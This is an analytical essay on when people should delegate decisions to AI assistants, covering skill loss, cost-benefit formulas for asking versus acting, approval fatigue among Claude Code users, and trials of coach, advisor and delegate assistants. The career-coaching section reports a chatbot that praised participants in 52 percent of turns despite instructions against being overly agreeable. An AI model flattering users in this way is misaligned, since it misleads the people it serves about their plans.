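Losing a skill is often harmless. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and people later had similar worries about calculators. Margondai and colleagues argue that AI is different because it can replace judgment, whereas a calculator replaces only arithmetic. Their argument is a good reason to be careful about which abilities people give up, but it doesn't show that they should keep them all.

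Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose "governable dependence" as the goal, meaning reliance on AI that people can observe, that suits the person's role, and that preserves or develops the abilities the person still needs. They don't specify those abilities, but say they depend on what the person must be able to do later. For everyday choices, the test is whether the person will have to check the machine's work, contest a decision or take over.

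A nurse getting a mortgage for her first flat needs to understand that mortgage, but she doesn't need to become good at choosing mortgages. She loses little practice by letting software compare forty of them, because she may not choose another for years, and by then she will have forgotten most of what she learned and the offers will have changed. She is unlikely to have to take over the comparison at short notice, and if she did, she could ask a broker. But before she signs, she needs to check that the software used the right income and took into account that she may move within three years, because repaying the loan early could be expensive. She also has to know the terms well enough to contest any fee the lender later charges wrongly.

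Budgeting is different because she does it every week and uses the same judgment whenever she buys something. If the hospital cuts her hours, she may have to decide that same week what to give up. An app can record and total her spending without taking away much practice that she needs. If it also decides what she can afford, she gets less practice making those trade-offs and may be slow to make them when her income falls. She could keep the skill by setting the limits herself and occasionally planning a week without the app.

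She could also measure whether her judgment is slipping. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular tests with the AI switched off. If Q is the person's unaided score and t is the time of the test, the rate of change is:

(Q at t₂ − Q at t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose the nurse guesses her monthly spending before she opens the app. If her guess is 95 percent accurate in January and 89 percent accurate in July, her score has fallen by an average of 1 point a month. Di Santi and Florida have tried this measure only in a computer simulation. The measure also can't show why a score fell. The nurse might have had a baby in the spring, which would make anyone's spending harder to guess.

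They treat any fall in skill as a sign that the arrangement is unsustainable, which is too strict for a household. Guessing a little less accurately does the nurse no harm if she can still tell in time that she is running short of money. How much a larger loss should count depends on what the app saves her. Her retired neighbour, who has a steady pension and always spends less than he receives, could stop budgeting altogether and probably never need the skill again.

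## How can the right amount be calculated?

The nurse needs a common unit to weigh her budgeting skill against the evenings the app saves her. Money is the obvious candidate, because people already trade it for time, better products and, in experiments, control over a decision.

### The value of more thinking

Computer scientists faced a simpler version of this problem in programs that have to act under time pressure. A chess program with three minutes left can examine more positions or move now. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that such a program should pick the calculation with the highest value of computation. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, use a definition that amounts to:

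value of computation = expected value of the choice after thinking − expected value of the choice now − cost of thinking

A person who follows this rule keeps thinking while the value is positive and then stops. Thinking that can't change the choice is a waste, however interesting the result. For example, a man who will take the cheapest flight whatever the seats are like gains nothing by looking up the legroom. Other steps are worth taking only because they make later steps possible. Oh and Gobet trace this point to a model of planning by Callaway and colleagues. For example, finding out how much data you use won't tell you which phone plan is cheapest until you also look up the prices.

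Developers can train a machine to ration its own reasoning in this way. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), who rewarded a language model for how much its written reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each word or part of a word it wrote. The trained models reasoned longer on hard problems than on easy ones. But the penalty reflects only the machine's effort, so a model could save a few words by leaving out an explanation that would have spared its user ten minutes of checking.

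### Adding a second thinker

When a person and a machine share the reasoning, the costs fall on both of them, and the person may also care who decides. One way to put all of this together is:

net value = quality of the choice − the person's thinking and checking time + value of control − future loss of skill − machine cost

This sum combines terms from published research for illustration and is not an established formula. The first two terms come from work on the value of computation, the third from experiments on control premiums, and the fourth from research on skill loss.

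Quality means how much better off the choice leaves the person, judged by the standards they would hold after careful thought. The time includes reading recommendations and explaining things to the machine. For a car enthusiast who enjoys the research, that time counts as a benefit. The value of control is the person's control premium. The loss of skill is the chance of needing the skill later, multiplied by how much worse off the person would be without it.

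Suppose Daniel, who left his pension plan to an assistant, now needs a phone plan. The best one would cost him $120 a year less than his current plan. He values his time at $20 an hour and control at 10 percent of the $120 stake, or $12. If he compares the plans alone, he spends three hours and saves $80 on average. With an advisor, he spends half an hour checking the recommendation and saves $110. A delegate that picks the plan and switches him to it saves $115 and takes none of his time. The advisor saves slightly less than the delegate because Daniel occasionally turns down a good recommendation. The last two terms are close to zero because the machine costs a few cents and he will rarely need to be good at choosing phone plans.

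| | Alone | Advisor | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the choice | $80 | $110 | $115 |
| Cost of his time | $60 | $10 | $0 |
| Value of control at 10% | $12 | $12 | $0 |
| **Net value** | **$32** | **$112** | **$115** |
| Net value with control at 15% | $38 | $118 | $115 |

The delegate is better by $3. If control is worth 15 percent of the stake, the advisor is better by $3 instead, and the two are equal at 12.5 percent. The average premiums in the experiments are on both sides of 12.5 percent, so this calculation doesn't show which is better for a typical person. The choice hardly matters, because at $20 an hour, ten minutes spent on it would cost more than the $3 difference.

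The percentage matters less than the amount Daniel applies it to. If his yearly phone bill is $600 and he values control at 10 percent of it, control is worth $60 to him and the advisor is the better choice by $45. As with the mortgage, the experiments on control don't show which amount is the right base.

But the value of control doesn't affect the comparison between working alone and using the advisor, because Daniel has the final say in both cases. Working alone comes out $80 worse, and it would match using the advisor only if he enjoyed comparing phone plans enough to pay $12 an hour to do it.

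### When the person knows more than the machine

Now suppose Daniel has two job offers, and the right one is worth $10,000 more to him than the wrong one. Alone, he would spend 20 hours on the decision and choose correctly 60 percent of the time, for an average gain of $6,000. With an advisor, he would choose correctly 80 percent of the time, for an average gain of $8,000, but he would still spend 15 hours describing what he wants and thinking about the answers. A delegate has the salaries and job descriptions but not his impression of the manager who interviewed him, and he has never mentioned that his wife wants to live near her parents, so it picks the right job only half the time.

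| | Alone | Advisor | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the choice | $6,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of his time | $400 | $300 | $0 |
| Value of control at 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| **Net value** | **$6,600** | **$8,700** | **$5,000** |

The advisor is the best option here even if Daniel puts no value on control, at $7,700 compared with $5,600 for working alone and $5,000 for the delegate. In that case, his time would have to be worth more than $200 an hour for the delegate to match the advisor.

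The two choices differ mainly in what Daniel's own thinking adds to the machine's. His half hour on the phone plan costs $10 and makes the result $5 worse. His 15 hours on the job cost $300 and make the result $3,000 better, because he has relevant information that the machine lacks. High stakes alone would not make his time worthwhile. If a choice were worth $10,000 but depended only on facts that the machine had, such as which of two identical loans was cheaper, Daniel's 15 hours would be wasted. And if he gave the machine all the relevant information about the jobs, delegating that choice might become the better option.

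The gains are the hardest numbers to get. Daniel can time himself and look up a price, but to fill in the first row, somebody has to know how good each choice would be for him.

### Paying for practice

Skill matters for the nurse's weekly budget, though it didn't for Daniel's phone plan. Suppose planning each week herself takes half an hour, which she values at $10, or $520 a year. There is a 10 percent chance each year that the hospital cuts her hours, and without practice she would then lose $1,000 in overdraft charges and late payments. The expected loss is $100 a year, so planning every week just to stay in practice isn't worth it.

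Planning four weeks a year herself would cost her only $40, which would be worth it if it kept most of her skill. The best arrangement may therefore be for the app to plan most weeks and for her to plan the rest. But the right amount depends heavily on how much practice a household budgeter needs to keep the skill, and nobody has measured that.

### When should a machine ask?

A machine can also act by itself when it is fairly sure what the person wants and ask when it isn't. Suppose Daniel's assistant is buying him a train ticket. It puts the chance that he would rather have the later train at 10 percent, and asking him would settle the matter. If it buys without asking, the expected loss is the chance of guessing wrong times what a wrong guess would cost. If it asks, the loss disappears but Daniel has to answer. So it should ask when

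chance of guessing wrong × loss from a wrong guess > cost of the question

A question that takes six minutes of Daniel's time, including the time to get back to what he was doing, costs $2. If a wrong ticket would cost him $30, the expected loss is $3 and the assistant should ask. If it would cost $10, the expected loss is $1 and the assistant should buy the ticket without asking. The two options are equally good when a wrong ticket would cost $20.

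An answer doesn't always rule out a mistake. If asking would only reduce the chance of a mistake from 10 to 4 percent, with $30 at stake, the question is worth 6 percent of $30, or $1.80. That is less than asking costs, so the assistant should act without asking.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a program developed at Microsoft that read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option had one value if the user wanted the help and another if not, and LookOut picked the option with the highest average value, weighted by the estimated probability.

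Suppose an appointment is worth $10 to a user who wants it, an unwanted one does $10 of harm, and a question costs $2. If p is the probability that the user wants it, the expected values are:

- do nothing: 0
- ask: 10p − 2
- act: 10p − 10(1 − p)

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 20 percent, and acting without asking is better than asking when p is above 80 percent. The upper threshold comes from the same rule as in the train ticket example, which is that the program should stop asking when the chance that it is wrong, times $10, falls below $2. If an unwanted appointment did $30 of harm, p would have to be above 93 percent before the program should act without asking. If the harm were still $10 but a question cost $5 or more, asking would never be the best option.

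Horvitz points out that the thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted window does more harm to someone who is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. When someone is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold should be lower. LookOut could also do only part of a task. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and let the user pick the day, so a wrong guess did less harm and the program didn't have to ask a question.

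Many systems instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works badly when stakes vary. Language models in the study had two guessing tasks, identifying an animal for 1 point and diagnosing a disease for 10 points. At 90 percent confidence, guessing loses an average of 0.1 points on the animal and 1 point on the disease, so a question that deducts half a point might be worth asking only about the disease.

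Dong and colleagues' method estimates how much each possible question would improve the final choice, subtracts a penalty for asking, and acts when no question is worth the penalty. In the guessing tasks, with a penalty of 0.01 points per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence level. Across the guessing tasks, flight recommendations and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set the stakes and the penalty themselves. An assistant in ordinary use would have to estimate both, and it could easily ask too much or too little if its estimates were poor.

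### Correcting instead of asking

If Daniel can exchange the ticket for free until evening, a wrong guess takes him only a few minutes to fix. If we value his trouble at $1, the expected loss is 10 cents, and the assistant should buy first and let him correct any mistake.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes such corrections into account. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected net benefit is greater than that of acting now. A test with ambiguous questions compared a version in which the assistant's first answer was final with one in which the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, the assistant needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods tested with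 the same model needed more.

They also tested it on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the unstated ones. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked also did about 6 percentage points worse, so asking more questions doesn't always improve the result.

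Having the machine reason longer did not replace asking the user what they meant. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of an ordinary assistant based on GPT-5.4-mini above its low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. More reasoning can't reliably identify the meaning the user had in mind if the request contains no clues to it.

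Language models played the users in all these tests. In 72 of 89 cases, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer, but this doesn't show how patiently real people answer questions or correct mistakes. The assistant also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer would be useful only when combined with the answer to another.

### What a question costs

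The $2 price of a question assumes that Daniel has only one assistant. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a person who oversees several agents at once and can answer only one question at a time. They account separately for the interruption, the effort of answering and the delay to each waiting task. A question worth asking on its own may not be worth asking if it delays a more urgent one.

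An agent can often look for the answer before asking the user. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Daniel's old emails show which seat he likes, and that each search finds the information half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the information is there, so the chance falls to 21 percent for the second search and 14 percent for the third. As the chance keeps falling, asking Daniel eventually becomes a better choice than searching again.

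Wang and colleagues prove that agents can't find the best policy by looking only at their own tasks, because the right question to answer next depends on all the waiting questions. They also find that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, since the person can answer while the agent does that work. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the agents know their chances of finding the information and that the person's answers are always right, but people may become less reliable after answering many questions in an hour.

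### The cost of checking a proposal

Advisors avoid asking some questions by making a proposal that the person can accept or reject. The person then has to check the proposal, and the effort this takes is the evaluation cost. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) gives the example of a sweeping rewrite that would improve a computer program but take too long to inspect. A smaller fix may be more useful because the programmer can verify it.

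In their model, the chance that a person accepts a proposal depends on the value gained minus the evaluation cost:

chance of acceptance = σ(κ × (value gained − evaluation cost))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50 percent, and κ measures how decisively the person responds to the difference. The effort of evaluating the proposal rises with the proposal's distance from what the person has now, and it rises faster for some people than for others.

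Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a proposal of size t that gains t and costs 0.5t² to check. For an everyday version, take the nurse's app, which can propose several changes to her monthly budget at once. Each change is worth 1 unit to her, but several are disproportionately hard to check because they affect each other. If she spends less on groceries, for example, she may eat out more. With κ set to 1, the model gives:

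| Changes proposed at once | Value gained | Evaluation cost | Net gain | Chance she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 18% |

She is more likely than not to accept any proposal smaller than 2, but her net gain is highest at 1. She would probably accept a proposal of size 1.9, yet gain almost nothing after the effort of checking it. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of how much an assistant helps.

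A developer could easily aim for the wrong size. If the app maximised the average improvement to the budget, meaning the value gained times the chance that the nurse accepts, it would propose changes of size 2, and the effort of checking them would cancel out the whole gain. The nurse would do better if the app proposed a change of size 1 and, once she had accepted it, another. Provided that the changes make sense separately, she would still gain 2 units, but checking would take 1 unit of effort in total instead of 2.

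Zhu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. In one, a user moves along a corridor that splits into four branches and prefers the end of one branch, but the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant has five chances to propose where to move, and distant places are harder for the user to evaluate. When evaluation was hard, an assistant that accounted for this difficulty and planned two proposals ahead got the user to the right place in 51.5 percent of 200 runs. One that also learned about the user but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5 percent, and one that always proposed the place with the highest value never succeeded. When evaluation was easier, planning ahead gave no advantage over the simpler methods.

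The successful assistant also learned from rejections. If a user turns down a proposal that would clearly have helped, the proposal was probably too hard to check, so the next one should be smaller. In a second simulation with only two proposals, the assistant began with a modest one to find out which of two goals the user preferred, and succeeded 81.5 percent of the time. A version that planned equally far ahead but didn't account for what it would learn from the first response succeeded 55.5 percent of the time. Earlier, *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) showed in a simulated maze that an assistant could infer how forgetful a user was from the user's moves. It could then give one user a small reminder and another direct advice.

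The 2026 simulations used simulated users instead of real people. These users followed the same equation that the assistant used to predict them, which gave it an advantage it would not have with real people. The simulated users could only accept or reject a proposal, while a real user might edit it or ask about it. Zhu and colleagues concede that distance may be the wrong measure of difficulty for some tasks, and that their planner would not scale to open-ended ones. The planner also optimizes only for the best final result. It treats the effort of evaluating a proposal as a reason people reject it, but doesn't count that effort as a loss to them.

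### How people use approvals and questions

Users of AI agents often approve what they can't easily check, contrary to another of the model's assumptions, that people tend to reject it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required users to approve each action by default, and they approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

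An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with people ceasing to check as the effort adds up.

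The net-value sum shows how this can make a safeguard cost more than it saves. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $1,000 of damage. A user who catches 17 percent of dangerous commands prevents an average loss of 17 cents per request. Reading each request for ten seconds costs about 6 cents at $20 an hour, so checking is worthwhile. After 50 requests, the same user catches 5 percent and prevents an average loss of 5 cents, which is less than the reading costs.

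Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Perhaps they take plans more seriously than individual commands because plans come up less often and depend more on what the user wants. The plans may also have been wrong more often than the commands. Either way, users seem to think more carefully about approving a plan than about approving a command.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and correcting,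 which makes sense if most mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of actions by agents on its wider platform were irreversible.

Some of this difference may come from who keeps using the product. Programmers who never came to trust Claude Code probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so those who remained might have been more willing to let it work alone from the start.

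On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). A well-timed question would presumably have brought out some of that information earlier.

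These figures don't show that Claude asked the right amount. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself also classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. Nearly all of the evidence concerns programmers, who can often run the code to see whether it works, whereas Daniel can't test a job before he accepts it.

### Can control have a price?

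The net-value sum includes terms for keeping the final say and for staying able to judge unaided, but not for having a choice rest on one's own reasons. Researchers could try to measure what people would pay for that, but some people would object to putting any price on it. A husband choosing an anniversary present may feel that the three hours he could save shouldn't be weighed against choosing it himself. A mother might feel the same if someone offered to pay her to miss her son's wedding. An economist could record her refusal as a very high price, but she would say that she was refusing to put a price on being there.

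It is hard to avoid putting values on outcomes entirely, though. Horvitz notes that designers and users do so implicitly when they set the thresholds for asking and acting by hand. Suppose Daniel tells his shopping assistant to ask before it spends more than $50. If a question costs him $2 and a wrong purchase would waste the whole amount, asking about a $50 purchase is worthwhile only if at least 4 percent of such purchases would be wrong. If only 1 percent would be, he is paying $2 to avoid an expected loss of 50 cents, and the other $1.50 is what he gives up for control, whether or not he thinks of it that way.

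But this shows only what he gives up, and he might change the rule if he saw the figure. How much people will pay also depends on how much money they have. A poor woman may offer less for control than a rich one because she needs the money more, even if she cares just as much about deciding for herself. A company that used such offers to decide how much control to give its customers would give the poor woman less.

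The calculation also covers only one choice at a time. Daniel may lose nothing he cares about when software picks his phone plan, his meals or a film for the evening. But after some years, he might mind that software had picked most of what he does. He would see that loss only by considering the choices together.

He could instead exclude some decisions from the calculation. He might resolve to always choose his own job, and use the calculation only to decide how much help to get. In the example, this costs him nothing, because the advisor was the best option anyway. But suppose the machine improved so much that delegating the choice to it would gain him $9,500. Leaving out any value he places on control, the advisor would still gain him only $7,700, so his resolution would cost him $1,800. He would then have to judge, without the calculation, whether making the choice himself was worth that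 much to him.

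## Which kind of help works best: coach, advisor or delegate?

The gains in Daniel's examples were made up, but researchers have run real trials that compare AI help against a written form, another kind of AI help, or no help. The best kind of help seems to depend on what the person lacks, since someone who can't understand an official letter needs different help from someone who doesn't yet know what she wants.

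### Explaining the options

A machine that explains the options gives the lightest kind of help, because the person still does the forecasting, weighing and choosing. This help can still make a difference, as the redesigned New York court summons did. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that the new form cut missed appearances by 13 percent, from 47 to 40.8 percent. Ludwig and colleagues report a slightly larger drop of 7 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Adding text messages with the key details cut missed appearances from 37.9 to 29.9 percent, a drop of 21 percent. Fishbane and colleagues credit the two changes with preventing about 30,000 arrest warrants over three years.

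The new form helped people without taking away any of their control. Most people with a summons would presumably rather go to court than risk arrest, so once they knew when and where to go, they had little left to decide. But about two in five people who received the new form still missed their court date. Some may have been unable to leave work, a problem that a clearer form can't solve.

Explanations also help less when the hard part is deciding how much each consideration matters. The nurse could learn from a plain summary of two mortgages what each would cost if she moved within three years, but not how much the freedom to move is worth to her.

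Research teams redesign few letters, but people could ask a language model to explain almost any confusing letter and what to do next, as Ludwig and colleagues did with the summons. However, a model that copied the date wrongly would do more harm than a bad layout.

### Three assistants in one game

Zhu and colleagues compared the coach, the advisor and the delegate in *Choose Your Agent*, a chip-trading experiment. The 243 players each played three games in groups of three, with a different assistant in each game that they could ignore on any turn. Each colour of chip was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Players earned a bonus that depended on their gains and averaged $4.50.

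The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained. In an earlier experiment with the same rules but no AI, groups achieved 53.7 percent.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the group's share of possible gains, compared with no AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Offers that players made with the assistant | 55% | 43% | 49% |
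| Players who would choose this assistant again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The remaining 21 percent of players wanted no assistant. The advisor was by far the most popular, yet groups with access to it gained almost nothing over groups without AI. The delegate did best, but its advantage is not statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues blame what they call a human filter. Players changed 29 percent of the offers that the advisor drafted for them, reducing the size of the trade more often than increasing it. After reading the coach's comments, they changed their own offers only 31 percent of the time. When they were deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96 percent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite. The delegate's offers went to the other players unedited.

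A player's wish for control can also cost the others money, because two people share the gains from every trade. Someone who insists on a cautious one-for-one swap reduces the partner's gain as well as their own. Each trade changes which chips the players hold, and so which trades are possible later. In games with the delegate, players who never used it to make offers still gained 21.6 percent more than players in the games without AI, perhaps because they received better offers.

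But the human filter doesn't fully explain the results. This table shows the average joint gain from each accepted trade.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made with the assistant | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Offers players made alone | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Even after all the players' edits, offers made with the advisor were almost as good as the delegate's, and players accepted nearly the same number of them (158 and 160). Most of the difference comes from the offers people made alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bold offers improved everyone's trading, but they concede that good bargainers may have preferred to bargain on their own when the alternative was a delegate. If so, some of the delegate's apparent advantage came from those players' skill.

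The rules also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, which left less time to read the advisor's or the coach's suggestions. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players that the AI traded better than people do, so the 44 percent who preferred the advisor didn't know that they might do worse by keeping control.

More importantly, the researchers had set each chip's value in advance, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. This resembles Daniel's phone plan, where his own thinking added nothing to the machine's. It is much less like dividing an inheritance between three sisters, where a one-for-one swap might be worth keeping because it seems fair and the sisters will have to get along afterwards. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about trust in lasting relationships.

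They suggest a compromise in which the delegate prepares an action, shows it with its reasons, and carries it out unless the person objects within a set time. People would keep the final say without having to approve each action. They haven't tested this. It would save little effort for a person who felt obliged to check every action.

People may also feel less responsible for what a delegate does. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, measured this partly through people's sense of time. When people feel they caused something, the gap between their action and its result tends to seem shorter than it was. Participants who gave a computer an instruction felt they had caused its first action, but not the final outcome. When asked directly, though, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided it was meaningful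 and their instruction had been specific.

Daniel may therefore feel more like he made the choice if he tells a delegate to find the cheapest plan with 20 gigabytes of data than if he tells it to sort out his phone. But the more specific instruction takes a little thought, so he saves less effort.

### A coach compared with a form

Choosing a career is a harder test of an assistant, because many people don't know what they want when they start. Soh and colleagues ran a trial to test whether talking to an AI about the choice helps more than writing alone. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes the trial and analyses its conversations.

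Participants did one activity a day for four days. They chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps, and imagined their future self and the people who would support them. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this with either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a static online journal that asked nearly the same questions. They ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a broader sample of 277 Americans, of whom 224 completed it.

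The daily surveys suggested that both formats helped. But in the larger study, people who used the chatbot ended up less settled than people who used the journal.

| Measure at the end of the larger study | Chatbot compared with journal |
|---|---|
| Exploring a choice in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with a commitment | −0.07 |
| Committing to a career | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
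| Doubt about one's career | +0.04 |
| Flexibility about one's career | +0.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |

These are standardized effects, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.1 small. A month later, the chatbot users were also exploring a wider range of careers (+0.13). For a 25-year-old who had settled too early on law, more doubt and exploration could be an improvement. But the programme was also meant to help people commit to a path, and the chatbot did worse at that than a journal, which costs almost nothing to run.

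To find out why, Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 turns of conversation from both studies. Two people coded a sample by hand, and the researchers coded the rest with language models that had matched the two coders' judgments. They recorded, among other things, when the chatbot praised a participant, raised a doubt or asked for a decision.

In the larger study, people who received more praise from the chatbot did no worse on any outcome. They reported more doubt, but they had been more doubtful to begin with, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for that. The chatbot had been instructed not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised participants in 52 percent of its turns and challenged them in 1.2 percent. More than half of the participants never received a challenge. Everyone received some praise, so the data can't show how people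 would have done without any.

In the larger study, the chatbot asked participants for a decision about ten times on average, and those it asked more often ended the programme with more doubt about their plans (a standardized association of 0.25). When the chatbot asked one participant whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better, the participant answered that it would be a combination of both. The chatbot then asked which one felt like the right next step, and the participant guessed seeking advice, maybe next week.

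When the chatbot asked participants to commit to a decision, about 15 percent of their answers were not decisions, and it nearly always asked again. Just over half of the repeated requests produced a commitment, but participants expressed these commitments less firmly (3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with about 4.3 for other commitments). Someone using the journal, by contrast, could write "a combination of both" and move on to the next question.

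This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is observational. The researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the journal, but they didn't randomise how many requests the chatbot made. Suppose a woman finds out on the second day that the course she needs costs more than she can afford. She hesitates, so the chatbot asks her again. She ends the week doubtful, but she would have even if it had asked only once. Adjusting for how doubtful people were at the start doesn't solve this problem, since her doubt arose during the programme.

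There are other reasons to be cautious about the link. It was the only one of 32 that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, it is based on data from 107 people, and it was weaker and not significant among the students. It also does not explain the rest of the trial's results, because requests for a decision did not predict lower commitment. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly varying whether the chatbot repeats its question.

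Nepal and colleagues recommend that such a chatbot ask for each decision once, treat "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking someone to choose it. These rules have no downside and would be sensible even if the pressure turned out to be harmless.

### When a coach does as well as a form

Another trial, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), found no such disadvantage. It asked 517 working adults to set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked to Leon, an AI coach based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for an average of about 22 minutes. Another spent at least 20 minutes on a written questionnaire about similar topics, and a third group only entered its goals. Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress. The results cover the 323 who returned and passed the attention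 checks.

| | AI coach | Questionnaire | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards goals (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| How specific the goals were (0 to 4) | 2.04 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The coach's users reported more progress than people without support, but not significantly more than people who filled in the questionnaire. The coach's users also had much more specific goals and felt more accountable for carrying them out. They were no more or less committed to their goals than the other groups.

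Schimpf and colleagues argue that feeling accountable helped people make progress. They estimate that it added about 0.15 points to the coach's advantage over the questionnaire on the seven-point scale. But they didn't randomly vary how accountable people felt, so people who already intended to work hard may have felt more accountable. Since the two groups' overall progress hardly differed, the extra accountability can't have made much practical difference within two weeks.

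Together, the two trials suggest that much of a coach's benefit comes from the questions, and that people can get most of it by answering them in writing. Schimpf and colleagues' exploratory analysis also suggests this. People in both groups felt that they had reflected in a structured way, and this feeling was associated with greater progress.

The conversation may matter more when the coach uses it to find out what a person has overlooked. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built a coach that does this for major decisions such as whether to buy a home, change jobs or have a child. The user first writes down their thoughts alone. The software sorts these into thoughts about feelings and values, thoughts about outside facts and constraints, and thoughts about past experience. It then scores each category:

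attention to a category = number of thoughts + number of supporting details

A man deciding whether to move to another city might write three thoughts about rent and salary and give a reason for each of two of them. That topic would score 5. He might mention that he would miss his brother, which would score 1, and say nothing about earlier moves, which would score 0. The coach could then ask how his last move went, or ask him to say more about his brother. It updates the scores after each answer and never gives advice.

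The researchers compared this coach with a simpler one that used the same language model and had the same aims but kept no scores. All 128 participants were facing a major decision of their own. Of those who used the scoring coach, 72 percent agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44 percent for the simpler one. The two coaches did about equally well at helping people elaborate on their thoughts. The simpler coach pushed everyone towards analytical language, even those who had begun by writing mostly about emotions, while the scoring coach's users kept more of their original style.

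This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scoring coach's prepared questions included ones about people's gut feelings and what their heart wanted. Such questions would naturally lead people to use more emotional words and to agree that the questions had helped with heart and gut. Tarvirdians and colleagues also didn't follow up on what people decided. Their study shows that a machine can detect which kinds of thoughts a person has left out, but not that the person chooses better as a result.

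Ten participants complained that the coach only asked questions or said they had expected advice as well. This fits the negotiation experiment, where almost three times as many players preferred the advisor as preferred the coach. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and advice, but worry that advice given too early could undermine users' autonomy.

### Making people think before they accept advice

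Designers have also tried to keep people from accepting an advisor's recommendations thoughtlessly. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. For example, a program might ask for the person's own answer before showing the machine's. They found that such features can reduce overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendations even when they are wrong. But Zhu and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people may prefer an assistant that takes less mental effort to one that gets better results.

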